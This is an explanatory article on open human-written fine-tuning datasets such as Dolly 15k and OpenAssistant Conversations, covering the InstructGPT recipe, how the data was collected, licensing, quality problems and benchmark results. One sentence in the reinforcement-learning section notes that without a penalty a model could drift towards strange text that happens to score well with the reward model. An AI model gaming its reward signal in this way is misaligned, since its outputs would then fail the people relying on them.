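# Open human-written demonstration datasets for fine-tuning language models: Dolly, OpenAssistant and their successors

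## Why open developers lacked demonstration data in early 2023

Open human-written demonstration datasets are public collections of prompts and answers, written by people, that developers use to turn a general language model into an assistant. The best known are Dolly 15k, which the software company Databricks released in April 2023; OpenAssistant Conversations, which a volunteer project released the same month; and No Robots, which the AI company Hugging Face released later that year. OpenAI had shown in 2022 how much a model gains from such data but kept its own collection private, and the open datasets were attempts to supply a public one.

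Developers first train a language model only to continue text, most of it from the web. The result is called a base model. Given a question, it produces whatever might plausibly come next on a web page, which often isn't an answer. A demonstration is a prompt paired with a good answer, such as a request for five science fiction novels followed by five suitable titles. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a base model further to reproduce the answers in a set of demonstrations.

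*Hello Dolly* (Conover, Hayes and colleagues, 2023) compares one model's responses to the same requests before and after SFT. Asked for five science fiction books, the base model wrote a paragraph in the voice of a procrastinator who had read nothing all year. After SFT, the model produced a numbered list, though it included *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy* twice and *The Lord of the Rings*, which is not science fiction. Asked for a love letter to Edgar Allan Poe, the base model wrote something resembling a panel discussion of his career, with invented speakers. After SFT, it wrote a letter beginning "Dearest Edgar Allan Poe". Fine-tuning added little knowledge, but the model now did what the user had asked.

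### The InstructGPT recipe

The method comes from Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the OpenAI paper that introduced the InstructGPT models. It has three stages:

1. Contractors write demonstrations, and the developers fine-tune GPT-3, OpenAI's base model of the time, on them.
2. Contractors rank between four and nine model answers to the same prompt. The developers use the rankings to train a reward model, which predicts which answer people prefer. For each pair of answers the training loss is −log σ(*r*<sub>w</sub> − *r*<sub>l</sub>), where *r*<sub>w</sub> and *r*<sub>l</sub> are the scores of the preferred and the rejected answer and σ is the logistic function. The loss is large when the rejected answer scores higher.
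3. Reinforcement learning adjusts the model from stage one to produce answers that the reward model scores highly, with a penalty for drifting too far from the stage-one model.

The third stage, which depends on the second, gives the method its usual name, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Both later stages start from the fine-tuned model, so a developer without demonstrations could not begin either. The first stage alone also improved the model considerably. OpenAI's raters ranked plain GPT-3 lowest, followed by GPT-3 with a carefully written prompt, the SFT model, and then the full InstructGPT model, which they liked most. They preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

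About 40 contractors, whom OpenAI hired through the freelancing site Upwork and the data-labelling company Scale AI, wrote the demonstrations and ranked model outputs. OpenAI chose them with a screening test that covered, among other things, how well they answered sensitive prompts. The SFT training set held 12,725 prompts. Contractors wrote 11,295 of these, because early customers rarely sent GPT-3 prompts that looked like instructions, and the other 1,430 came from customers. The number of distinct tasks was smaller, because OpenAI often made several training items from one instruction by attaching different worked examples to it. Half of the demonstrations for contractor-written prompts were 18 tokens or shorter (a token is a word or a piece of one).

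Ouyang and colleagues also had contractors sort customers' prompts into ten kinds of use. The shares below are for the prompts used in the ranking stage, not the demonstrations. According to Databricks, its later Dolly 15k dataset covers seven of these categories.

| Category | Share of prompts | Typical request | In Dolly 15k |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generation | 45.6% | Write a short story about a bear at the beach | Yes |
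| Open question answering | 12.4% | Who built the Statue of Liberty? | Yes |
| Brainstorming | 11.2% | Suggest ways to regain enthusiasm for a career | Yes |
| Chat | 8.4% | Continue a conversation as a sarcastic chatbot | No |
| Rewriting | 6.6% | Make a formal text more light-hearted | No |
| Summarization | 4.2% | Summarize a text for a second-grade student | Yes |
| Classification | 3.5% | Rate how sarcastic a text is | Yes |
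| Other | 3.5% | Requests with no clear type | No |
| Closed question answering | 2.6% | Answer a question from a supplied story | Yes |
| Extraction | 1.9% | List the place names in an article | Yes |

Existing public data was a poor substitute for demonstrations. Researchers had assembled large collections of academic language tasks with instructions, notably FLAN and T0. OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 on roughly a million examples from each, and raters scored both resulting models below the one fine-tuned on about 13,000 demonstrations. Ouyang and colleagues thought this was partly because the academic datasets had overly uniform inputs and favoured tasks that a program can grade, such as classification and question answering. Those two tasks made up about 18% of what customers wanted, while open-ended generation and brainstorming made up about 57%.

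### What supervised fine-tuning optimises

During SFT the model assigns a probability to each token of a demonstration, given all the tokens before it, and training raises the probabilities of the answer tokens. Wang, Ivison and colleagues (2023), in *How Far Can Camels Go?*, a comparison of open fine-tuning datasets, give the loss in a form equivalent to this:

$$L = -\sum_j m_j \,\log p_\theta(t_j \mid t_{<j})$$

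Here *t*<sub>j</sub> is the *j*-th token, *t*<sub><j</sub> is all the tokens before it, and *p*<sub>θ</sub> is the probability under the model's current parameters θ. The mask *m*<sub>j</sub> is 1 if the token belongs to an answer and 0 if it belongs to a prompt. With natural logarithms, an answer token that the model gave a probability of 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the loss, and one given 0.01 adds about 4.6.

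Take a conversation with two turns. A user asks for the capital of Tanzania (call this *x*<sub>1</sub>), and the answer is Dodoma (*y*<sub>1</sub>). The user then asks since when (*x*<sub>2</sub>), and the answer is since 1974 (*y*<sub>2</sub>). The loss is

$$L = -\log p_\theta(y_1 \mid x_1) - \log p_\theta(y_2 \mid x_1, y_1, x_2)$$

where each term is itself a sum over the tokens of that answer. Neither question adds anything to the loss, though both remain in view as context. The first answer has two roles, as a target in the first term and as context in the second. That context is always the answer in the dataset, even where the model would have produced a different one. The marker that ends each answer counts as well, and from it the model learns to stop.

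SFT trains the model to imitate the example answers, including their length and mistakes. The formula is the same whether an answer is true or false, and whether a person or a model wrote it, so it matters a great deal who or what produced the answers.

### The substitutes of March 2023

OpenAI published the InstructGPT method and some of the models' outputs on academic benchmarks, but not the demonstrations or the rankings. Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues (2023) wrote in *OpenAssistant Conversations* that human feedback data is expensive to make and often stays proprietary.

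Base models were easier to get than demonstrations. In February 2023 Meta released LLaMA, a family of strong base models, to academic researchers. Within weeks, Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues at Stanford found a cheap way to get demonstrations too, which they described in *Alpaca* (2023). They showed samples from 175 human-written examples to OpenAI's text-davinci-003 and had it generate more instructions, together with the answers. This produced 52,000 demonstrations for less than $500. Fine-tuning the smallest LLaMA model on them took three hours and cost less than $100. In a blind comparison judged by five members of the team, Alpaca won 90 times and text-davinci-003 won 89. The test was small, the judges had a stake in the result, and the team warned that it might be limited in scale and diversity, but it was enough to make the approach very attractive. Alpaca also imitated text-davinci-003's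 style, typically giving shorter answers than ChatGPT because text-davinci-003 did.

Others followed the same month. *GPT4All* (Anand, Nussbaum and colleagues, 2023) collected about a million answers from OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo to prompts from public datasets, then removed refusals, malformed text and very short replies, which left 437,605 prompt-response pairs. LMSYS's *Vicuna* (2023), built mostly by university researchers, used some 70,000 conversations from ShareGPT, a website where people posted their exchanges with ChatGPT. People had written the prompts, but the responses, which SFT trains a model to reproduce, still came from OpenAI's model. LMSYS did not release the dataset.

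All three therefore faced the same restriction in OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2023). The 14 March version forbade customers to "use output from the Services to develop models that compete with OpenAI". Taori and colleagues prohibited commercial use of Alpaca because of this rule, LLaMA's non-commercial licence and the lack of adequate safety measures.

### Dolly 1.0

Databricks removed one of these obstacles on 24 March 2023, when it announced Dolly, now usually called Dolly 1.0. Instead of LLaMA, Conover and colleagues used GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter base model from the research group EleutherAI that was almost two years old and open to commercial use. They fine-tuned it on the Alpaca data in 30 minutes on one machine. They argued that the ability to follow instructions might depend more on a small, focused set of examples than on a larger or better base model. If so, open developers mainly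 lacked examples, and Databricks had used someone else's. The same day, in a blog note also titled *Hello Dolly*, Simon Willison (2023) regretted that the company had reused "license-encumbered" samples and expected someone to make a free replacement soon.

Databricks announced Dolly 2.0 in *Free Dolly* (2023), 19 days after releasing Dolly 1.0. According to the announcement, the main question from people who wanted to try the first model was "can I use this commercially?" Dolly 1.0 had cost less than $30 to train, but its training data contained OpenAI output, so the answer was "probably not!" Databricks believed that Alpaca, Vicuna, GPT4All and a similar model called Koala had the same problem. Its chief executive, Ali Ghodsi, said in VentureBeat's *Databricks releases Dolly 2.0, the first open, instruction-following LLM for commercial use* that "the whole community has been tiptoeing around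 this".

GPT4All shows how easily a developer could replace a base model with a restrictive licence. Anand and colleagues faced "massive demand" for a commercial version, which LLaMA's research-only licence prevented, so they repeated their training on GPT-J. The new model no longer depended on LLaMA, but the answers in its training data still came from GPT-3.5-Turbo.

### Contract terms and dataset licences

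The "probably" in Databricks' answer reflects real legal doubt. A copyright licence is permission from the rights holder, and its conditions apply to anyone who relies on it to copy or adapt the work. OpenAI's rule was instead a promise that customers made in exchange for using a service. In the same terms, OpenAI assigned its rights in the output to customers, who could use it commercially and even sell it if they complied with the terms. The terms prohibited competing models but did not define "compete". A company that built a general-purpose assistant on Alpaca's data had good reason to worry. The case was much less clear for a narrow internal tool, and OpenAI's *Business Terms* (2023), from August of that year, expressly allowed customers to train models that mainly classify or organise data.

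It is also unclear whom such a promise binds. Hartford argues in *Demystifying OpenAI's Terms of Use with Regards to Dataset Licenses* that the restriction binds only the person who used the service, so someone who downloads the published Alpaca dataset has not promised OpenAI anything. The argument is plausible but incomplete. Many people who might download the dataset have OpenAI accounts and may be bound by the terms themselves. Under the 2023 wording, a customer who broke the terms also might never have received the rights to pass on. LMSYS took its conversations from a public website but still made its demo subject to OpenAI's terms.

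Legal scholars have since questioned whether the restrictions would be enforceable even against customers. In *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, Henderson and Lemley (2025) argue that courts have compelling reasons not to enforce many of them, including that they constrain competition and "create quasi-copyright ownership where none should exist". They concede that developers would then have fewer tools against harmful misuse. They also caution against taking such terms at face value before courts have tested them, though untested terms were still a risk for a company choosing training data in 2023. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), in force since 1 January, still prohibits using output to develop competing models, while assigning to the user whatever rights OpenAI has in that output, "if any".

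Human-written answers avoid the question because their authors don't need to use OpenAI's service. Use of the dataset still depends on the publisher's licence, and three types recur in these collections. A permissive licence, such as Apache 2.0, allows any use, including commercial use, with few conditions. A ShareAlike licence, here the Creative Commons licence CC BY-SA, also allows commercial use but requires anyone who distributes an adapted version to keep the same terms. A NonCommercial licence, here CC BY-NC, forbids commercial use. In April 2023 Databricks released Dolly 15k under a ShareAlike licence, and the OpenAssistant project released the first version of its conversations, OASST1, under a permissive one.

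Kilcher and colleagues also wanted human authors because they considered machine-generated instruction data limited in complexity, creativity and quality. They attributed these limits to its makers' use of a fixed list of instruction types. Alpaca's near-tie with text-davinci-003 could not settle whether they were right, since it measured only how closely Alpaca matched the model that had generated its training data.

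## April 2023: how Dolly 15k and OpenAssistant Conversations were collected

When Databricks released the dataset, it said more than 5,000 of its employees had written the roughly 15,000 records in March and April 2023. Mike Conover, an engineer on the Dolly team, said in the Latent Space podcast interview *Mapping the future of truly Open Models and Training Dolly for $30* that his team put the tasks into Google Forms and Ghodsi emailed thousands of people twice a day to urge them on. The company also ran a contest. According to SiliconANGLE's *Databricks releases Dolly 2.0, an open-source AI like ChatGPT for commercial use* (2023), the tasks included explaining why people like comedy movies and writing a love letter.

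Each Dolly 15k record contains an instruction, a response, a category label and, for some tasks, a reference text. Databricks used the seven categories from InstructGPT and added an eighth, free-form one. It told contributors that they could use Wikipedia for some categories but no other website. It also told them not to write instructions or responses with generative AI, since pasted ChatGPT answers would have revived the doubts about OpenAI's terms.

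Halfway through the collection, Databricks let employees answer questions written by their colleagues. They had to choose only questions they could reasonably expect to answer correctly, and rephrase them. This probably made the data more realistic, because people who write both the question and the answer tend to ask what they already know how to answer. Hard questions could still go unanswered, since employees could skip them.

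Conover said summarization examples were the hardest to collect, because the writer has to work through a long text and think about it, whereas he could list the people and places in a Wikipedia passage while watching television. He also thought long answers were important, because his team had noticed that a model fine-tuned on short answers gives short answers itself, so a model meant to explain how to build a campfire needs to see full explanations in training.

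### Errors and repairs in Dolly 15k

Databricks kept its guidelines short so that more people would complete the tasks. It warned in the dataset's documentation that this was "possibly at the cost of rigorous compliance" with the task definitions, and added "Caveat emptor" (buyer beware). Ghodsi sounded more confident on launch day, when he told VentureBeat, "We looked over all the answers."

The later repairs suggest that nobody had checked the records very closely. Databricks removed records whose response only repeated the instruction. Where the reference text was identical to the response, the company deleted the reference text and moved the record to open question answering. It also removed citation marks that employees had copied with Wikipedia passages. There were probably few outright duplicates. Argilla's version of the dataset has 15,015 records, and Hugging Face's copy, *databricks-databricks-dolly-15k*,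 has 15,011. Databricks last updated the dataset on 30 June 2023.

Weak answers are harder to find than duplicates, and there seem to be many more of them. Argilla, which makes data annotation software, organised a clean-up with its users. Argilla's *Curate an instruction dataset for supervised fine-tuning* describes how annotators check that the instruction, reference text and response are clear, correct and suited to the category, then rewrite any that aren't. Annotators changed "an important percentage" of the records they checked, most often the response. But according to Argilla's *databricks-dolly-15k-curated-multilingual*, they edited only about 400 records by hand, under 3% of the dataset. The rest went through automatic processing only, so the curated version still has a brainstorming record with the instruction "How do i accept the change" and the response "Embrace the change and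 see the difference".

Cleanlab's *How to detect bad data in your instruction tuning dataset* found "lots of bad data" in Dolly 15k. Cleanlab sells software for finding such errors, so it had a reason to stress them, but its finding is consistent with Argilla's experience.

### The licence and Wikipedia

Dolly 15k includes passages from Wikipedia that were already under CC BY-SA 3.0, a ShareAlike licence. Databricks couldn't simply put them under a permissive licence, so it released the dataset under CC BY-SA 3.0 too. It might have licensed its employees' own writing separately, but a single licence is easier to follow.

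Argilla's curated version accordingly has the same licence on Hugging Face. However, the metadata for a copy of Dolly 15k on the hosting site DagsHub wrongly lists the licence as CC BY 3.0, which has no ShareAlike condition. The description below it gives the correct licence, but a developer who filters datasets by the metadata alone would miss that condition.

### How a conversation tree grew

OpenAssistant accepted help from anyone, and more than 13,500 volunteers contributed through a website that the project ran with LAION, a non-profit that publishes open datasets for AI. Kilcher and colleagues divided the work into small tasks, such as writing one reply or rating one message, so that people who left after a few minutes still contributed something usable.

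A Dolly record is a single exchange, whereas OpenAssistant collected conversation trees, in which an opening prompt has several alternative replies and each reply can branch again. Contributors wrote as prompter or assistant, and the roles alternate from one message to the next. Any path from the opening prompt to a later message is a linear conversation, called a thread in the OpenAssistant paper.

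OpenAssistant's documentation includes part of a tree in which one opening question, "Why can't we divide by 0?", leads to more than one conversation. Two assistant replies each give a reason. Below the second, the prompter says that maths is confusing and mentions irrational numbers, and another assistant reply explains what those are.

Writing prompts was especially popular, and contributors produced far more than others could answer, so a lottery decided which ones would continue. The site kept at most 100 conversation trees active at a time. Three contributors also reviewed each opening prompt, because dozens of later tasks might depend on it. If they judged it spam or unsuitable, the tree ended there.

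The site then asked people for replies. Kilcher and colleagues changed the settings during collection, but in their published version a message could have at most two replies, an assistant reply got one follow-up from a prompter, and a tree could be at most five levels deep. The goal was nine messages per tree. A tree that fills up evenly reaches this number at its fourth level:

- one opening prompt
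- two assistant replies to it
- two follow-ups, one for each reply
- four assistant replies, two for each follow-up

The site favoured messages with fewer than two replies when it handed out writing tasks. This helped to produce alternatives that people could compare.

Under the guidelines, writers of assistant replies were to use only verified information, warn about risks in areas such as medicine and law, and ask for clarification if a request was unclear. If they gave an opinion as the assistant, they had to present at least two common viewpoints without adopting any of them.

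Three contributors checked each reply for spam and could flag problems such as hate speech, personal information or the wrong language. They also rated qualities such as creativity and politeness on five-point scales, although the site requested the full set of ratings for only one in ten of the prompters' follow-ups. The software deleted a reply that got more than four red flags and halted a tree if more than 25 people declined to answer one of its messages.

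Finally, three contributors ranked the alternative assistant replies. Under the guidelines, they were to prioritize factual accuracy and helpfulness and disregard length. They were to rank a reply that admitted not knowing the answer below a correct reply but above an incorrect one. The tree was complete once it had all its messages and had gone through moderation.

### Merging three rankings into one

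The three rankers often disagreed, so Kilcher and colleagues combined their rankings using a variant of ranked pairs, a voting method that Nicolaus Tideman described in 1987. For each pair of answers, the method counts how many rankers preferred one to the other. It then adds the majority preferences one at a time, starting with the most one-sided, and skips any that contradict those already added.

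Suppose that two rankers put three answers in the order A, B, C and the third puts them in the order B, A, C.

| Pair | Rankers who prefer the first | Rankers who prefer the second | Majority preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 2 | 1 | A over B |
| A and C | 3 | 0 | A over C |
| B and C | 3 | 0 | B over C |

The method first adds the two unanimous preferences, A over C and B over C, and then adds A over B, which is consistent with both. No answer beats A, so A comes first. B beats C, so the merged order is A, B, C.

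Contradictions arise when majority preferences form a circle. If three rankers order the replies ABC, BCA and CAB, two prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Ranked pairs adds two of these preferences and skips the third. With three rankers, every majority in such a circle must be 2–1, so the result depends on how the software breaks ties. This can't happen when a prompt has two replies, the maximum under the published settings, because the method then amounts to a majority vote.

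The merged order does not preserve the vote margins. In the example above, A ranks above B after a split vote and B ranks above C after a unanimous one, but the order A, B, C makes both preferences look equally certain. A reward model trained on the order alone therefore gets no information about this difference.

### Points, moderators and the toxicity check

Volunteers earned points for completing tasks, with more for demanding ones such as writing assistant replies. Writers earned many of the points for a reply later, if other people accepted it and ranked it highly, and could lose points if people marked it as spam. Daily, weekly, monthly and all-time leaderboards showed the totals. There were far fewer moderators than users, so a separate leaderboard, the "Trollboard", helped moderators decide whom to check first. It ranked users by the negative labels, reports and down-votes on their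 messages. Moderators could delete a single message or everything a user had written.

Kilcher and colleagues tested the results of this moderation with Detoxify, a program that scores text for six kinds of toxicity. They used 74,781 messages in English, Spanish, Russian, French and Italian, and left out unfinished trees because moderators might still remove messages from them. Deleted messages had higher average scores in all six categories, including these three:

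| Detoxify category | 3,422 deleted messages | 71,359 retained messages |
|---|---|---|
| Obscene | 1.965% | 0.574% |
| Identity attack | 0.651% | 0.121% |
| Sexually explicit | 1.39% | 0.177% |

The messages that moderators deleted were more toxic on average than those they kept, but their toxicity scores were still low, so most must have been deleted for other reasons. Kilcher and colleagues mention factual errors and poor grammar, and OpenAssistant's documentation lists wrong language tags as another reason. Deleting a message also removed all the replies below it, however good they were.

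The averages also don't show how many harmful messages remained. The average score for sexually explicit content, 0.177% over 71,359 messages, could come from about 125 messages scoring 100% and all the others scoring zero. Detoxify doesn't check whether an answer is true, and the test left out about 17% of the dataset's messages because Detoxify did not support their languages. Kilcher and colleagues warned that unsafe content might remain.

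### Pasted and synthetic text

OpenAssistant's guidelines prohibited pasting in unedited text from other sources, including ChatGPT. The organisers banned people they caught doing so and deleted their contributions. They also searched for phrases typical of ChatGPT, such as "as a large language model" and "knowledge cutoff after September 2021". This search would miss answers from which someone had cut the phrases, as well as the many ChatGPT answers that never contained them. Only a suspicious reviewer could catch those. Kilcher and colleagues acknowledged that they couldn't remove all ChatGPT text, and nobody knows how much is left.

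The dataset also includes 8,576 messages, about 5% of the total, that the project labels as synthetic. One is a story written by an early OpenAssistant model. Developers who want only human-written text can easily remove these messages using the labels. Undeclared ChatGPT answers are a bigger problem, because the dataset was meant to offer an alternative to them.

### What OASST1 contains

OASST1 covers everything that OpenAssistant had collected by 12 April 2023, the day Databricks announced Dolly 2.0. It has 161,443 messages, of which 91,829 are from prompters and 69,614 from assistants, along with 461,292 quality ratings. Much of it is unfinished:

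| Part of OASST1 | Trees | Messages |
|---|---|---|
| Complete trees | 10,968 | 92,365 |
| Single prompts waiting in the lottery | 52,159 | 52,159 |
| Other trees, including abandoned and halted ones | 3,370 | 16,919 |
| Total | 66,497 | 161,443 |

Almost a third of the messages are therefore unanswered prompts, which are no use as demonstrations. The complete trees have 8.4 messages on average, close to the goal of nine. The file OpenAssistant suggests for most training leaves out spam and deleted messages and is slightly smaller than the complete set, with 10,364 trees and 88,838 messages.

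OpenAssistant Conversations spans 35 languages, but about 45% of the messages are in English and 27% in Spanish. Kilcher and colleagues attribute the large Spanish share to publicity from well-known figures in the Spanish-speaking machine learning community. The amount of data in a language mostly reflects who heard about the project. Catalan, for example, has more messages than Italian or Japanese. Twenty-two languages have fewer than 1,000 messages each, and Slovak has 19.

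OASST1 has a permissive licence, Apache 2.0. OpenAssistant didn't ask contributors for Wikipedia passages, which Databricks had asked for in some of its categories.

### Who wrote the data

A small number of very active volunteers wrote a large part of OASST1, so their interests and opinions are probably overrepresented. Conover said Dolly 15k has a similar imbalance, but he thought it was milder than in a project open to the whole internet. He also believed employees had more reason to write useful answers because they were helping their own company.

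Kilcher and colleagues report that 89.1% of OpenAssistant's annotators identify as male and that their median age is 26. These figures come from a survey the project announced on Discord, its community's chat service. Only 270 people responded, about 2% of the volunteers, and active members were more likely to see the survey and answer it. The survey is therefore weak evidence about the typical volunteer, but it may better describe the people who wrote most of the text, since active members wrote the most.

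About 59% of respondents agreed that the messages they had rated or ranked were of really high quality, and 11% disagreed. However, they were judging a project they had volunteered for, and 96% said they were glad to have contributed.

Databricks's pool of writers had a similar imbalance. In Tech Brew's *Why Databricks tapped its entire workforce to write training data*, Ghodsi said that the writers came from 40 countries and many different jobs, but that they were "mostly male employees" of a technology company, with "very few doctors, very few musicians". He argued that the data could still suit business uses and hoped that others would add to it. Search Engine Journal's *Open Source Language Model Named Dolly 2.0 Trained Similarly To ChatGPT* reports that Databricks also acknowledged that some of the writers were not native English speakers and that biases in Wikipedia might carry over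 into the dataset.

Both projects recruited large numbers of people without getting a representative group. Kilcher and colleagues suggested using randomly chosen Wikipedia pages to set the topics of some conversations. That would widen the range of subjects, but the people writing the answers would probably still be mostly young men.

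## 2023: what models trained on the two datasets could do

Dolly 2.0, released in April 2023, is a set of three models made by applying SFT on Dolly 15k to Pythia, a family of base models from EleutherAI. Pythia is newer than GPT-J and, like it, is open to commercial use. According to Databricks' *dolly-v2-12b Model Card*, the largest of the three follows instructions surprisingly well, which its base model did not. But its average score on seven standard tests of school science, common sense and reading was barely higher than the base model's. The table gives these averages as geometric means, where 1 is a perfect score.

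| Model | Parameters | Fine-tuning data | Base model | After SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolly 1.0 | 6 billion | Alpaca | 0.566 | 0.583 |
| Dolly 2.0 | 3 billion | Dolly 15k | 0.523 | 0.545 |
| Dolly 2.0 | 7 billion | Dolly 15k | 0.544 | 0.573 |
| Dolly 2.0 | 12 billion | Dolly 15k | 0.560 | 0.568 |

The 12-billion-parameter model scored below Dolly 1.0, which is half its size and was trained on synthetic data. Databricks believed that the composition and size of the fine-tuning datasets explained this, but said a firm answer would need further study.

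That caution was sensible, because nothing in the other rows suggests that the human-written data was worse. The 7-billion-parameter Dolly 2.0 gained about 0.03 over its base model, more than Dolly 1.0 gained over GPT-J. The largest model's low mean comes mostly from one test, BoolQ, which asks yes/no questions about a passage. Its score there fell from 0.67 to 0.57, not far above random guessing. Without that fall, its mean would have been 0.582, almost the same as Dolly 1.0's.

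None of the seven tests measures how well a model answers an open-ended request. For such requests, Databricks listed only weaknesses, including mathematics, programming, factual errors, lists of a set length and "having a sense of humor". The new model had also lost some abilities of "the original model", presumably Dolly 1.0, such as writing well-formatted letters.

### OpenAssistant's three training stages

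Dolly 15k has one answer per record and no rankings, so it supports only SFT. OASST1 has multiple ranked answers per prompt, and Kilcher and colleagues used it for all three stages of the InstructGPT method. For SFT, they used threads from the conversation trees.

The reward model also starts as a language model. Kilcher and colleagues replaced its last layer, which predicts the next token, with one that produces a single number, *r*<sub>θ</sub>(*x*, *y*), as the score of reply *y* in conversation *x*. If a prompt has *K* ranked replies, there are *K*(*K* − 1)/2 pairs to learn from, and the loss for that prompt is InstructGPT's pairwise loss, averaged over them:

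$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{\binom{K}{2}} \sum_{(y_w,\,y_l)} \log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x, y_w) - r_\theta(x, y_l)\big)$$

As before, *w* and *l* mark the preferred and the rejected reply, and σ is the logistic function. A pair adds about 0.13 to the sum if the better reply scores two points higher, 2.13 if it scores two points lower, and 0.69 if the replies tie. The loss depends only on differences between scores, so all the scores could rise by the same amount without changing it. Kilcher and colleagues could add a term to stop the values from growing too far apart.

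For the reinforcement learning stage, Kilcher and colleagues used an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO). The SFT model practises on unanswered prompts, so those that are useless as demonstrations can still serve here. In its usual form, the quantity that training tries to raise is the score minus the penalty for drifting from the SFT model:

$$R(x, y) = r_\theta(x, y) - \beta \sum_t \log \frac{\pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

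where π is the model in training, π<sub>SFT</sub> is the unchanged SFT model, and β sets the strength of the penalty. A token to which the new model gives a probability of 0.6 and the SFT model gave 0.3 costs 0.69β. The penalty matters because a reward model makes mistakes. Without it, the model could drift towards strange text that happens to score well.

### What the rankings added

Kilcher and colleagues tested models built on Pythia, LLaMA and Falcon, another base model with a permissive licence. The first column gives the average score on the same seven tests that Databricks used. "Vicuna Elo" is a chess-style rating based on a language model's comparisons of answers from different systems. HumanEval checks whether short programs written by the model work, and OpenAI Evals is a varied set of tasks that OpenAI published with GPT-4.

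| Model | Seven tests | Vicuna Elo | OpenAI Evals | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5 Turbo) | – | 1110 | 0.87 | 0.72 |
| Pythia-12B, SFT | 60.28 | 997 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| LLaMA-30B, SFT | 68.03 | 979 | 0.52 | 0.20 |
| LLaMA-30B, RLHF | 68.51 | 1068 | 0.51 | 0.15 |
| Falcon-40B, SFT on top-ranked OASST1 threads | 74.04 | 1192 | 0.26 | 0.09 |
| Falcon-40B, SFT on a data mix | 74.40 | 1053 | 0.44 | 0.13 |

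RLHF raised LLaMA-30B's Elo rating by 89 points, which corresponds to winning about 63% of comparisons with the SFT version. Its programming score fell, and the other two scores hardly changed. In 2022, OpenAI had reported a much clearer benefit from RLHF.

Kilcher and colleagues suspected that their rankings were partly to blame. OpenAI's contractors had ranked answers written by the SFT model, whereas OpenAssistant's volunteers ranked replies written by other volunteers. But during PPO, the reward model has to score text from a language model, which makes different mistakes from a person. When volunteers don't know an answer, they may write two vague lines, while a model may make up five fluent paragraphs. A reward model trained on few such paragraphs has little basis for giving them a low score. The explanation is plausible, but Kilcher and colleagues didn't test it in the paper. They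 planned to do so by collecting rankings of their own models' answers.

Stability AI was the first company to use OASST1's rankings in its own chatbot, StableVicuna, which it released in April 2023 and called the first large-scale open-source chatbot trained with RLHF. It fine-tuned Vicuna further on OASST1, GPT4All and Alpaca. For the reward model, it used 7,213 preferences from OASST1, 160,800 from Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset and 348,718 from Stanford Human Preferences, which records people's preferences among answers to questions in 18 subject areas. Only 1.4% of the preferences came from OASST1, so StableVicuna's performance is weak evidence of the quality of OASST1's rankings.

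OpenAssistant also trained its own models partly on answers written by other models. The published settings for its LLaMA-30B SFT model, apparently the training run behind the scores above, combine OASST1 with Dolly 15k, grade-school mathematics, the Vicuna conversations and Code Alpaca, a set of programming answers from text-davinci-003. In the data mix for Falcon, Vicuna and Code Alpaca made up about 30% of the examples, OASST1 about a third and Dolly 15k about a sixth. Because these mixes included answers from OpenAI's models, the doubts about OpenAI's terms applied to them too.

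### Gains over base models and the comparison with ChatGPT

Kilcher and colleagues wrote that models trained on OpenAssistant Conversations consistently outperformed their base models, but their figures do not quite support this. Falcon's average on the seven tests rose from 72.29 to 74.04 with OASST1 alone, while Pythia-12B's barely changed, going from 60.33 to 60.28. For LLaMA, they compared a tuned 30-billion-parameter model with an untuned 65-billion-parameter one, which scored 67.24. The tuned model beat the larger one, which is impressive, but the size of the improvement is unknown because they gave no score for the untuned 30-billion-parameter model.

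The first preprint, from April 2023, made the bolder claim that people in a preference study chose OpenAssistant's replies 48.3% of the time and GPT-3.5 Turbo's 51.7%. *Mini-Giants*, a survey of small language models by Zhou, Li and colleagues (2023), reports that this result came from 7,042 comparisons but only 22 prompts. If the votes were independent, the figures are accurate to within about 1.2 percentage points for those 22 prompts, but they are much weaker evidence of how the models compare on other prompts. heise online's article *OpenAssistant* identifies the model as a fine-tuned Pythia-12B and adds that some people probably preferred it because it censored less than ChatGPT.

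The revised paper, published at NeurIPS 2023, drops this comparison. Its Pythia-12B model trails ChatGPT by 113 Elo points in a rating based on preferences between chat answers, which would mean winning about one comparison in three. The gap is far wider in programming, which the rating clearly did not capture. Falcon trained only on top-ranked OASST1 threads had a higher Elo rating than ChatGPT but solved 9% of the HumanEval problems, against ChatGPT's 72%.

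### One base model, twelve datasets

These results combine the effects of the dataset, the base model and the training method. To separate them, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the same 13-billion-parameter LLaMA on each of twelve datasets in June 2023, and also tried two data mixes. The first, the human mix, combines Dolly 15k and OASST1 with two academic collections, FLAN V2 and a set of worked reasoning examples. The second adds ShareGPT conversations, Code Alpaca and GPT4-Alpaca, which pairs Alpaca's instructions with answers from GPT-4. They named the models trained on this larger mix Tülu, and later versions followed.

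Five of their six tests have answers that a program can check: general knowledge (MMLU), school mathematics, reasoning, question answering in 11 languages, and programming. The sixth, AlpacaEval, uses GPT-4 as a model judge and reports how often GPT-4 preferred the tested model's answer to one from text-davinci-003. Answer length in the table is the average number of tokens per answer in the training data.

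| Fine-tuning data | Answer length | AlpacaEval | Average of six tests | Average without AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | 33.6 |
| Dolly 15k | 91 | 13.7 | 30.5 | 33.9 |
| OASST1 | 212 | 58.1 | 36.9 | 32.6 |
| Alpaca | 65 | 21.9 | 29.0 | 30.4 |
| GPT4-Alpaca | 162 | 63.1 | 37.6 | 32.5 |
| ShareGPT | 358 | 70.5 | 42.0 | 36.3 |
| Human mix | – | 35.0 | 39.2 | 40.1 |
| Human mix plus GPT data | – | 56.5 | 45.2 | 42.9 |

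OASST1's large lead over Dolly 15k on the six-test average depends largely on the one test scored by a judge. On the other five tests, Dolly 15k comes out slightly ahead, and neither dataset changed the base model's average by a full point. Adding GPT data to the human mix raises the six-test average by 6.0 points, but the five-test average by only 2.9.

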